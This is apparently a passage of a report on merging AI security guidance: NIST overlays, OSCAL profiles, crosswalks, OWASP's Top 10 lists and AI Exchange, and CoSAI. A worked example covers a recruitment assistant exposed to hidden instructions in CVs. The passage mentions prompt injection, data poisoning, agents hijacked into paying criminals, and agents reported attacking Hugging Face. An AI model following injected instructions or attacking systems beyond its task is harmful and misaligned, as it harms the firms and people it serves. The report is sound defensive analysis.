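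"Use-first" can also discard explanatory text as well as a parameter. If a firm imported the moderate baseline and then an overlay based on NIST's outline, the program would keep the baseline's version of the five controls that appear in both. The firm would lose the overlay's explanatory text, which is all that NIST has added to four of the five. Importing the overlay first avoids this, but doesn't help if two overlays have advice on the same control.

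OSCAL offers two ways to handle duplicate controls. A firm can give one of the duplicates a new identifier, which keeps both versions but makes it harder to see that they are the same control. Or it can import the control once and add both explanations in the modify step. This takes more work, but an auditor can then find all the advice in one place.

Overlays may also conflict over whether to include a control. Within a single import, an instruction to exclude a control overrides an instruction to include it. The exclusion doesn't affect other imports, so if one overlay drops a control and another keeps it, the combined list includes the control. This is safer, but it could restore a control that somebody removed for good reason.

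A program must stop if it cannot obtain a catalogue or profile that it has to import, but it must continue if it cannot find a parameter that it has to set. In the second case, NIST recommends a warning but does not require one. A mistyped parameter identifier could therefore leave the old value in place unnoticed.

### The assumption that a baseline is already in place

In its outline, NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level and that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short. Five of the eleven worked controls are in that baseline: AC-06 (least privilege), CM-02 (baseline configuration), CM-04 (impact analysis), RA-05 (vulnerability scanning) and SI-04(02) (real-time monitoring). The other six, all enhancements, are not.

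The assumption is risky for a small firm that has never used a baseline, which could mistake the overlay for a complete list of what to do about AI. Even if the firm carried out all eleven worked controls and the 48 further candidates, it would have no controls from nine of the twenty SP 800-53 families, including those for staff training, incident response, contingency planning (which covers backups), and identification and authentication. AC-02, the control on managing accounts, is also missing, so the firm could restrict its training pipeline's account, as NIST suggests, and still leave a former employee's administrator account open.

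NIST also lets an overlay include an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the organisation has already implemented the base control in the surrounding IT system. Seven of the eleven worked controls are enhancements, and none of their six base controls is among the eleven. A firm that implemented SC-07(10) but not SC-07, for instance, might install a leak-detection tool on one internet connection without knowing that the system had two others.

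The low baseline would fill only part of this gap. According to the tables in SP 800-53B, it includes SC-07 and three of the other base controls. It leaves out SA-11 (developer testing) and SA-15 (development process), which three of the worked enhancements build on.

The moderate baseline also does not always contain the control that an enhancement extends. One of the 48 candidates, SA-17(03), covers formal proofs about a system's design, but SA-17 itself is only in the high baseline. Another candidate, PT-03(01), extends a privacy control. SP 800-53B puts such controls in a separate privacy baseline, and NIST's assumption covers only the security baseline. The list of candidates is provisional, so NIST may correct this, but it should check the base control for each enhancement individually.

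OSCAL's default setting would help here, because when a profile's author selects an enhancement, the program also adds the base control unless the author has switched this off. This would add six base controls to the eleven controls in the worked example, giving the small firm a list of 17. But a firm with the baseline already in its profile would get duplicates and would need a merge rule to handle them.

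A firm that says it has implemented the moderate baseline may not have every control in it. NIST's SP 800-53B lets organisations remove controls if they can justify and document the decision. A recruitment firm might rate its system as moderate because applicants' data is confidential, but rate the harm from corrupted data as low. It could then argue for removing SI-10, the control on checking inputs, because NIST lists it among the controls that support only integrity. Removing it would be a mistake for a firm that reads CVs from strangers. An overlay could prevent this by naming the baseline controls that readers must not remove.

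NIST knows that the assumption will not suit everyone. SP 800-53B acknowledges that municipalities, emergency services and small businesses may lack the resources that the baselines assume. In the outline, NIST says it intends to revisit the assumption and asks reviewers to suggest alternatives. Each overlay could start with a short list of prerequisites. For the eleven worked controls, the list could name the six base controls, account management, authentication, backups and incident response. It would not replace the baseline, but a small firm would be more likely to act on it than on an instruction to implement 287 controls.

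### A worked example

Suppose a recruitment firm uses a predictive model to score applicants, as in NIST's second use case, and adds an assistant that runs on a rented language model. The assistant reads CVs and covering letters, extracts each applicant's qualifications and experience, and passes them to the scoring model. It can also send applicants standard messages. The counts below are only illustrative, because another firm could reasonably choose different controls and nobody has tested this combination against attacks.

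The firm keeps all 287 controls in the moderate baseline, adds the eleven worked controls from NIST's outline, and leaves the 48 candidates for later.

NIST has not yet published an overlay for generative AI, so the firm uses SAFE-AI, MITRE's framework linking threats to SP 800-53 controls. It uses the rows for indirect prompt injection, because strangers write the CVs, and excessive agency, because the assistant can send messages. Together these rows list eight different controls: AC-05, AC-06, AU-06, CM-05, CM-07, SI-03, SI-04 and SI-10.

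The firm then adds AC-04(09), an enhancement that calls for people to review certain flows of information. It applies this to the link between the two systems, where a recruiter compares the extracted qualifications with the original CVs for a sample of applicants. Adding AC-04(09) is the firm's own judgement, because SAFE-AI does not attach it to either threat and NIST's outline does not include it.

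| Source | Controls taken | Already on the list | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate baseline | 287 | 0 | 287 | 287 |
| NIST's outline for predictive AI | 11 | 5 | 6 | 293 |
| SAFE-AI, two threats | 8 | 8 | 0 | 293 |
| The firm's own addition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 294 |

The assistant is probably the more exposed of the two systems, yet SAFE-AI adds no new controls for it, because all eight are already in the baseline. Those controls still require extra work for the assistant. Under SI-10, for example, the firm already checks that the scoring model receives a plausible number of years' experience, but for the assistant it also has to look for hidden instructions. If the firm judged its progress by the number of controls, it could easily miss this work. It should record the two systems separately under SI-10, each with its own test.

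Thirteen of the 19 entries from the outline and SAFE-AI were already in the baseline, but only AC-06 appears in all three sources. NIST's text for AC-06 covers separate identities for pipelines and services, while SAFE-AI uses it to limit what the assistant can reach, so the firm keeps both explanations. The outline also has SI-03(08) and SI-04(02), which nearly duplicate their base controls in SAFE-AI, SI-03 and SI-04. A program that compares identifiers would not flag these pairs, although the same team would probably handle both controls in each pair.

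Combining the guidance produces one conflict between parameters. The firm already scans its computers every month under RA-05, while the outline schedules scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model. The firm can follow both schedules, so it keeps the monthly scan and adds the others. If it had let a program replace one value with the other, it could have lost the monthly scan.

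A more serious conflict would arise if the firm adopted all 48 candidates. One of them, SI-10(05), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, but the firm wants applications from strangers. The firm can limit the file formats that the assistant accepts, but not the sources. It also should not treat the assistant's output as a trusted source for the scoring model, for the same reason as in the bank's payslip example.

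The combined list still has gaps. The firm has put off the outline's candidate controls on personal data, though it should consider them before most of the others. The list also doesn't specify which tasks belong to the language model's supplier.

### Crosswalks and their limits

The sources in the example were fairly easy to combine because they all used SP 800-53 control numbers. To combine guidance that uses different numbering, an organisation needs a crosswalk. NIST has proposed one for AI developers that would map SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A and the draft misuse guidance, AI 800-1. NIST says this would help developers build on their existing practices, but that the work depends on resources.

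A match in a crosswalk means that two items are related, but one may not be able to replace the other because they may differ in strength. For example, the ETSI standard recommends that system operators analyse their logs, whereas AU-06 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to review its logs at a frequency it sets. If a crosswalk matched the two, an operator that followed only the ETSI requirements might wrongly report that it had AU-06 in place.

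Matched items may also have different purposes. SP 800-218A recommends that developers confirm the integrity of training data before use, including by checking for signs of poisoning. SI-07 in SP 800-53, which covers unauthorised changes to software and information, would be a reasonable match. But if an attacker poisons records before the developer collects them, no later change is needed, so an SI-07 check could miss the poisoning.

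The mismatch is greater for AI 800-1. Access controls are mainly meant to keep unauthorised people out, but much of the concern about misuse is that people with permission to use a model will ask it for something harmful. A developer could match the two sets of guidance line by line and still have no way to deal with a paying customer who wants help with an attack.

Matches are also often uneven. NIST matches the CSF outcome PR.AA-01 to fourteen controls, but an organisation with one of those controls has probably not achieved the outcome, and an organisation that has achieved it may not have all fourteen. These errors add up if someone uses one crosswalk to map a supplier's questionnaire to the CSF and another to map the CSF to SP 800-53.

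Crosswalks would be more reliable if they showed whether the items in each pair were equivalent, partly overlapped, or differed in breadth, with the broader one marked. It would also help to list what a reader who had done one item still needed to do for the other. Without these notes, a crosswalk helps readers find the relevant text in another framework but is poor evidence that an organisation has followed that framework.

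### The Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI

Authors can avoid some of these problems by writing guidance for use with an existing framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, is designed to complement NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a related international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. The profile is for developers of large, advanced models that suit many purposes. It covers risks from stolen model weights to large-scale manipulation, so it is much broader than a security overlay.

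The Berkeley profile uses the NIST framework's numbering. Its advice on protecting model weights, for instance, is under Measure 2.7, so a company that already organises its work by the NIST framework can see where the advice belongs without a mapping document. Barrett and colleagues provide a separate one for other frameworks and laws, including the EU's AI Act.

The profile states that it does not provide all the guidance a particular industry or application may need, and it lists agents among the topics for future versions. It sets out high-priority steps that its users should take at a minimum, such as testing a model with simulated attacks and setting limits on acceptable risk. It calls this minimum a "baseline", although the term here does not refer to a list of controls, as it does in SP 800-53B.

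One of the steps helps prevent gaps between companies by saying that a company should take on a risk management task if it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Usually, the model's developer would handle risks inside the model, and the application builder would handle risks from connected tools. This rule would not settle every dispute, because a company can always claim that another is better placed, but it gives the two sides a reasonable starting point for a contract.

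The profile leaves important limits for each developer to set, so it is less likely than an overlay to conflict with other guidance over parameters. But two developers could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk. The profile also needs updating when related guidance changes. For version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues added material from the generative AI profile that NIST had released in July 2024. A company that uses several such documents together should record the version of each.

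The recruitment firm would not add anything from the Berkeley profile to its 294 controls, because it does not develop general-purpose models. But Barrett and colleagues also intend the profile to help deployers judge how closely a model's developer has followed good practice. The firm could ask its language model's supplier who tested the model, which weaknesses they found and how the supplier decided the model was ready for release. It could file the answers with the entries for its assistant, and ask again when the supplier changes the model.

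## What does community-developed guidance contribute?

An organisation that combines several pieces of guidance will probably use some that no government wrote. Volunteers write the guidance at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and member companies decide what the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes. NIST's staff write its guidance but ask the public for help at several stages.

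| | OWASP | CoSAI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteers | Member companies' staff and other contributors | Agency staff |
| Who decides what to publish | Volunteer project leaders | A board on which each sponsor has one vote | The agency |
| How outsiders take part | Editing text, suggesting changes, voting | Contributing through public repositories | Workshops, a Slack channel, written comments |

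### The OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP has two main AI projects. The AI Exchange is a free online guide to securing all kinds of AI, and the GenAI Security Project publishes shorter documents on generative AI and agents. Rob van der Veer of Software Improvement Group, a Dutch firm, founded the Exchange and still leads it. In November 2026, the Exchange reported that the guide was 383 pages long. Its contributors' page lists 83 people from 25 countries.

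The guide sorts threats mainly by where the attacker gets in. Input threats are attacks through crafted inputs, such as evasion and prompt injection. Development-time threats, such as data poisoning, are attacks on the development environment or the supply chain. Another group consists of conventional attacks on a running system, such as breaking into the server that holds the model. Separate chapters cover privacy, testing and the controls that every organisation should have.

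Readers can use this arrangement to choose what applies to their kind of system. A firm that rents a finished language model could leave most of the development-time chapter to its supplier and ask for evidence that the supplier has followed it. The manufacturer whose maintenance model retrains every night needs that chapter because the model is, in effect, always in development. Akto, a security vendor, similarly distinguishes the two OWASP projects by system type, saying that the Exchange suits any AI system and that people with generative AI should also consult the GenAI Security Project.

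Readers still have to do much of the work of selecting the guidance that applies to them. One item on the roadmap in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* is to make it easier for readers to recognise their deployment model and select only the relevant parts. The charter also favours a single coherent publication over several separate ones, which reduces contradictions but gives engineers a very long document to search.

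### From the Exchange into formal standards

The project says its material has shaped two formal standards. The first, ISO/IEC 27090, is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO (2026) listed it as in final production, with its first edition dated October 2026. The second, prEN 18282, is a draft European standard that sets cybersecurity specifications for AI systems in connection with the EU's AI Act.

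The best evidence is a message to OWASP's board, *OWASP's role in standardization*, in which the founder, van der Veer (2025), reported that the project had contributed its security framework to both standards. He was in a good position to know. In a slide deck, *AI and OWASP*, van der Veer (2024) listed ISO/IEC 27090 among his projects and described himself as co-editor in the European group working on the Act's cybersecurity requirements and as OWASP's liaison officer to the European standards bodies. Akto puts the contribution at 70 pages each in ISO/IEC 27090 and its privacy counterpart, ISO/IEC 27091.

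This makes a contribution very likely, but it doesn't show how much of the text survived. Van der Veer's message also proposed a publicity campaign, and Akto's figure appears to be second-hand. According to van der Veer, the European working group had approved its text by February 2025, but CEN's *prEN 18282* entry lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the formal enquiry, so the committee had 15 months to revise it. Comparing the Exchange's older versions with the standards would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

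The OWASP AI Exchange also helped review the European standard, prEN 18282, and credits 17 volunteers with doing so in summer 2026. The standard's entry still lists it as not harmonised, so a firm can't yet rely on it to show compliance with the Act.

### The Top 10 lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project is best known for its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks to software that uses large language models (LLMs). It published the first edition in 2023 and a second for 2025. The current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, is dated 3 August 2026. Each entry explains a risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests mitigations.

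| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too much access or freedom) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (use that exhausts a budget or service, or copies the model) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and similar text) | 7 | 8 |
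| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how an assistant stores and looks up text) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (software that trusts a model's output without checks) | 5 | 10 |

A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped furthest, but its entry now covers more, including leaks through programs that automatically fetch web addresses in a model's answer.

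A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, keeps memories and triggers further actions. An email assistant that only drafts replies would fall mainly under the LLM list. An owner who lets it send messages and remember earlier ones needs both lists.

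More than 100 people contributed to the agentic list over more than a year, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

According to OWASP, contributors to the 2025 edition of the LLM list brainstormed, voted and drew on practitioners' experience. In 2026 the project also checked the vote against incident records. ReversingLabs, another vendor, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. It reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

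The weighting can change how risks rank when the vote results and the incident data differ. Suppose each risk had a vote score and an incident score, both on a made-up scale of ten. A risk with 10 for votes and 1 for incidents would score 7.75 overall, while one with 3 for votes and 9 for incidents would score 4.5. With equal weights, the second risk would rank higher, by 6 to 5.5.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that voters ranked prompt injection first, though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh. The vote and the incident record largely agreed on excessive agency.

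The project's leaders said they favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus, and one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They also argued that prompt injection causes few recorded incidents because security teams work hard to stop it.

This second argument is plausible but hard to test, because it could be used to explain away a low count for any feared risk. The count could also be low because victims don't notice a hidden instruction, or because a database records the result, such as a leaked file, under a different heading. The project could test its explanation by comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones, which should have many more incidents if the explanation is right. The hijacking competition described earlier gives firmer support for taking prompt injection seriously, because attackers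 succeeded at least once against every model.

The incident data also has weaknesses. The project could not classify about 14% of the records. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws found in products, whether or not anyone exploited them, so the number of entries doesn't show how many attacks occurred. A quarter weight is defensible for data like this in its first year, but readers would learn more from seeing both rankings side by side, because a firm that already filters prompts carefully might want to start with misinformation.

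The leaders' main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and to limit what can happen then. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agreed in principle but feared that security teams would respond by adding approval steps. He argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs each time the agent runs, and that it is better to detect failures quickly and let the system correct itself. That could work well for a coding agent whose changes are easy to reverse, but it would do little for a firm whose agent had already paid a criminal.

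### The Coalition for Secure AI

OASIS Open, a standards organisation, launched CoSAI in July 2024. TechTarget's *What is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* names 14 founding sponsors, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The coalition began with three areas of work (the software supply chain, preparing defenders, and governance) and has since added secure design for agents.

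CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* gives every sponsor one vote on the governing board, which approves official publications and controls the budget. A technical steering committee directs the work and has one representative on the board. Some of the committee's seats are for academic, non-profit and government members. Anyone may contribute text or code, and the committee can appoint people from outside the sponsoring companies as maintainers, who review contributions.

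Members can also donate guidance they have already written, as Google did with its risk map. This saves time, but the donated work starts with one company's view of which parts of a system matter.

The original charter, CoSAI (2024), limits the coalition to security risks specific to AI systems. It excludes misinformation, bias and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. Misinformation is seventh on OWASP's list, so a firm that used only the coalition's work could miss a risk that OWASP found near the top of its incident record. The exclusion is still reasonable, because a false answer can do serious damage without any breach of security, and most of the coalition's subjects, such as proving where a model came from, would not help against it.

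### How NIST gathers input

NIST consults people on its AI guidance through workshops, online working sessions, written comments on drafts, and a community of interest, which is a group of professionals who advise a project. For the overlays, it also opened a Slack channel to anyone interested. Members can ask the NIST staff in charge questions and comment as the work proceeds, instead of waiting for a draft.

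In its January 2026 outline, NIST asked reviewers about the order and timing of the volumes, the method, the use cases, the layout and level of detail, and which controls to add. They had until 13 February to respond, a month after the workshop at which NIST discussed the outline.

The clearest effect of consultation is the overlay project itself, which NIST began in response to workshop feedback, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST later cut its predictive cases from four to two, but it is less clear why. NIST records the change in a footnote to the outline without giving a reason or mentioning any comment. Reviewers may have asked for the cut, since NIST had invited feedback on the concept paper, or NIST's staff may have thought of it themselves.

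NIST's essays for the spring 2026 sessions on the Cyber AI Profile are a better model, because they link proposed changes to commenters' objections. A similar record for the overlays would let contributors see whether their suggestions had made a difference. It would be particularly useful for the Slack channel, because people who don't join can't easily tell who asked for what.

### Speed, practical knowledge and free reuse

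Community projects can publish quickly. OWASP's GenAI Security Project published its agentic list and a new LLM list while NIST was still working on its first draft overlay. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because describing ten risks takes less precision than writing requirements that an auditor can test.

The Exchange can change faster still because it has no fixed editions. A PDF copy from April 2026, the OWASP AI Exchange (2026), had 321 pages, about 60 fewer than the November figure. One contributor added a control on isolating agents, with the example of OpenAI's agents attacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. But readers who consult the guide a few months apart may find different advice, so a firm should save a dated copy of whatever it follows.

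The contributors also include people who run or test AI systems for a living. The Exchange lists contributors from banks, consultancies, universities and security companies. One of them added a "staged commit" for agents' irreversible actions, which presumably means that an agent prepares an action and a separate step carries it out. A firm with a payment agent could use this directly.

The 2026 entry on unbounded consumption recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents, in addition to limits on the number of requests. Request limits alone may not control the cost, because a single request to an agent can set off dozens of searches, model calls and retries.

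Anybody may copy any part of the Exchange without permission or credit, so a firm could paste its text into its own policy or a supplier's contract. CoSAI's documents are also free to reuse but require attribution. NIST's publications are free too, so free reuse is mainly an advantage over bodies such as ISO, which sells its standards.

### Vendor influence

People who sell security products help write much of this guidance, and they gain if readers worry more. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced four new sponsors in the same press release as the 2026 list, and included praise from companies that sell protection for AI. The project also runs a directory of security products. The AI Exchange tells potential sponsors that they can gain visibility and help develop guidelines,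 standards and regulations.

Anyone can propose a change to the Exchange without sponsoring it. Under its rules, contributors may not promote commercial tools and are asked to disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite. The contributors' page lists most contributors' employers. The rules make open advertising unlikely, but they would not prevent a group of vendors from voting for the risk their products address.

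The advice itself is some evidence against such bias. To limit excessive agency, OWASP recommends giving a model fewer tools, each with fewer functions and permissions. An organisation can do most of this without buying anything.

CoSAI has the more direct conflict of interest, because companies that sell models and cloud services vote on its publications. They might prefer guidance that makes customers responsible for limiting a model's access over guidance that makes developers responsible when a model follows hostile instructions. The seats for outsiders are a partial safeguard, because they are on the steering committee, which has only one representative on the board, and the sponsors can outvote that representative. Publishing the votes and objections for each document would help readers judge how far commercial interests affected it.

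Many of the people who comment on NIST's drafts have a product to sell, unlike NIST's staff. Small firms are unlikely to have anyone with time to attend workshops or follow a Slack channel, so NIST also has to consider who isn't commenting.

### Uneven review

OWASP's documents go through different checks. An expert board evaluated the agentic list, and the incident data provided some check on the LLM list. The Exchange relies on its leaders and a group of authors to review hundreds of pages. It credits people for work ranging from substantial technical contributions to editorial fixes, so the number of contributors is a poor measure of how many experts examined a given page. Contributors must label material they produced with significant help from AI, so reviewers know where to look more carefully.

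Several people work on more than one framework. Apostol Vassilev, an author of NIST's attack taxonomy, sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list (Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, told a NIST audience that he also wrote an implementation guide for the UK government's AI Code (Sotiropoulos, 2026, *Agentic Security*). Their work across frameworks helps keep terms consistent and spreads good ideas. But if an OWASP list agrees with a government document, both may reflect the same person's judgement, so a firm shouldn't treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

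### Too many lists

OWASP alone has so much guidance that a team could spend weeks deciding what to read. It has the Exchange, separate Top 10 lists for machine learning, language models and agents, guidance on data security for generative AI, and a vulnerability scoring system. In 2026 it added a maturity framework for agents and accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcing rules while an agent runs.

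The meaning of a number can also change from one list to the next. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 list and means misinformation in the 2026 list. If a supplier's report mentions LLM07 without a year, the buyer can't tell which risk the supplier tested for.

OWASP mainly responds by mapping its documents to others. An appendix to the 2026 list links its ten risks to nine frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, and gives the version used for each. SP 800-53 is not among the nine, so an organisation that uses NIST's controls has to find a mapping elsewhere or make its own. The project has a separate crosswalk to security, risk and compliance frameworks. Such tables are useful to people who have already chosen a framework but give little help in choosing one.

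Some of the bodies have also agreed to coordinate through a forum called MOSAIC. Its founding participants include OWASP, NIST, CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation that also takes part. Van der Veer said that the forum's job was "not to build another framework". MOSAIC could help readers more by persuading its members to merge or withdraw lists than by producing more crosswalks. In the meantime, a firm can reasonably use one of the Top 10 lists to introduce its developers to the risks, the Exchange to look up details, and a numbered set of controls for work that will be audited.

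## Does scoped guidance work better than one general list?

Several scoped documents take more work to write, maintain and choose between than one general list, so they have to do something better to be worth having. "Better" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Possible benefit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer irrelevant controls | Judgements by people who know the system but not which list a control came from |
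| Fewer missed threats | Comparison with threats found in some other way, such as from incidents |
| More controls in place | Inspection of running systems, because people may overstate what they have done |
| Fewer successful attacks | Attack tests, or several years of incident records from similar organisations |

These benefits can conflict. A shorter list contains fewer irrelevant controls but can miss more threats than the full SP 800-53 catalogue. A firm could also put more controls in place without stopping more attacks if it chose the easiest ones to implement. Most studies of AI frameworks look only for gaps in the documents.

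### Auditing general frameworks line by line

Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, audited three general documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). None is mainly about security, but Madhavan and colleagues say many organisations use them as security guidance.

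Five researchers recorded every recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They rated each problem's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and combined the two into a risk level. Many of the 136 problems they found came from vague wording. For example, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

The headline result is that NIST's framework leaves 69% of identified risks "unaddressed", compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. These figures are the share of problems found in each document that the researchers rated high or extremely high, not the share of known threats that the document fails to cover. A document with one serious flaw and no others would therefore score worse (100%) than one with fifty serious flaws and fifty minor ones (50%).

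The percentages also don't match the counts that Madhavan and colleagues give when they discuss each framework:

| Framework | Problems found | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The recalculated shares are almost the same, so they give no reason to prefer one framework over another.

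More generally, expert scorers with the same instructions can agree and still misjudge how much harm a vague sentence will do. The five researchers agreed closely on what counted as a problem, but four industry specialists, who each spent about an hour checking part of the list, rejected twelve of the problems. One was the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer, which the researchers had considered unenforceable. The specialists pointed out that a firm can document the consultation.

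The audit included no scoped guidance for comparison. Its method came from a 2020 study that found 148 problems in three other digital compliance standards, so the same method may well find dozens of problems in any standard, scoped or not.

### Scoring frameworks against lists of threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) comes closer to comparing scoped and general guidance. It scores 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's guidance on agents came first overall, with 65.3% coverage. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office did best on the development and operation stages.

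Guidance about agents did best on threats to agents. This is mildly encouraging for scoping, but any other result would have been surprising. The study did not test the guidance on threats to a maintenance model, where it might do badly.

OWASP's 65.3% is also hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues say that no framework covers a majority of any category of threat. Both could be true if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by three. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below 2, which the study treats as the minimum to expect, and a document that covered none of the threats would still score 33%.

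The list of threats has problems too. A generative AI model drafted about 1,700 candidates, and one certified specialist did the initial review. Several of the final items describe much the same threat, an approval screen that hides what an agent's tools will do. A framework could therefore gain several points for one piece of advice about approval screens.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a search of an incident database, published research and code repositories for threats missing from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared ATLAS with their own classification and found that it had no entry for several attacks, including prompt theft. These comparisons are useful to the catalogue's maintainers, but they don't show whether the missing entries made firms that used it less secure.

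### How developers follow guidance

There is little survey evidence on how practitioners use AI security guidance, but studies of software projects provide some indirect evidence. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examines security issues reported by developers of AI projects. The most frequent was incompatibility between the software packages a project depends on, and existing frameworks had overlooked many of the issues. OWASP's list for language models advises developers to vet models and data before use, but the study found this difficult because models and data are hard to inspect. That list already covers only one kind of AI, so narrowing the scope of guidance does not by itself make it practical.

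Project files can also show which safeguards developers have put in place. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks were common but often covered only part of an agent's workflow. A survey that asked developers whether they tested their agents would not have shown this.

### An experiment in air-traffic control

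The closest experiment concerns air traffic control, not AI. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* reports a test in which 18 students, in nine teams, identified threats and controls for a remotely operated airport control tower. Five teams used a catalogue written for air traffic, with 32 threats in 155 pages. The other four used a general catalogue, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages. Independent specialists then graded the results.

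The students considered the air-traffic catalogue more useful, but their grades did not differ significantly between the two catalogues. With only nine teams, the experiment could have missed quite a large difference, so it doesn't show that the catalogues work equally well. The air-traffic catalogue was also far shorter and linked each threat to suitable controls, whereas people with the general one had to find the matches themselves. The students may therefore have preferred it for its better editing rather than its narrower scope.

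In a second experiment, 15 air-traffic professionals worked alone. Those with security knowledge got better grades with either kind of catalogue than without one, but this compares only four people with five. The results did not settle whether people without security knowledge could use a catalogue to match security specialists working without one. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on air-traffic professionals, reported that they could. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) appears to describe the same student experiment, so it is not independent support.

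The researchers also interviewed 20 practitioners. Senior experts tended to do their own analysis first, then consult a catalogue to check for anything they had missed. The researchers expected beginners to use a catalogue to find threats. Whether a broad or narrow list works better may depend on the reader, since a broad list is better for checking and a narrow one is easier to search.

### Security advice for the public

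Research on security advice for the public suggests that experts are poor at keeping lists short. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) identified 374 pieces of advice and asked 41 security professionals to evaluate them. The professionals considered 89% effective and, between them, placed 118 among the top five things a user should do. Members of the public placed 146 among their top three, and their priorities had little or nothing in common with the professionals'.

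Each professional saw only some of the advice, which may have made ranking harder. But Redmiles and colleagues suggest a more basic cause is that hardly anyone measures whether a piece of advice prevents attacks, so experts presume everything helps a little and have no grounds for removing anything. Redmiles and colleagues recommend comparing how often people are successfully attacked under different practices, then keeping the smallest set of practices that gives the most protection.

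The numbers do not apply to AI guidance, because the study excluded advice for IT departments. Unlike a household, an organisation can pay people to follow a long list and auditors to check their work. The study also compared its quality measures with people's reported behaviour, not their actual behaviour. The finding about experts is more likely to apply, since specialists write AI guidance too, and NIST had similar trouble setting priorities in its Cyber AI Profile. But that finding mainly supports short lists, which can be either general or scoped.

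### The case for a short general list

A short general list is easier to teach. A firm can train everyone on the same ten items and repeat the training every year. An engineer who moves from a maintenance model to an email assistant already knows the list, and two teams that work on connected systems use the same terms. The agent-hijacking competition also suggested that some defences are useful for many kinds of system.

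A single general list is also harder to evade. If agents have to meet extra requirements, a supplier has an incentive to call its product an assistant, or to define the system so that it excludes its payment tool. A general list removes that incentive, because relabelling gains the supplier nothing. It also protects firms that would have chosen the wrong category by mistake.

Finally, general advice goes out of date more slowly. Least privilege was good advice before language models existed, and it will probably still be good advice when something replaces them. Advice about one way of connecting tools to a model may last only a year or two, and old advice is hard to withdraw. The professionals in the study by Redmiles and colleagues still thought it harmful to change a password only after it was compromised, although NIST's guidance by then said otherwise. Each additional scoped document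 is another place where outdated advice can remain.

### The objection that general items are too vague

The main objection to one general list is that an item broad enough for every system may be too vague to implement or audit. Suppose one item is "protect the model from tampering". One firm checks a digital signature each time the model loads, while another only restricts access to the folder holding the file. Both can claim to have complied, and an auditor has no agreed test for whether the second firm has done enough.

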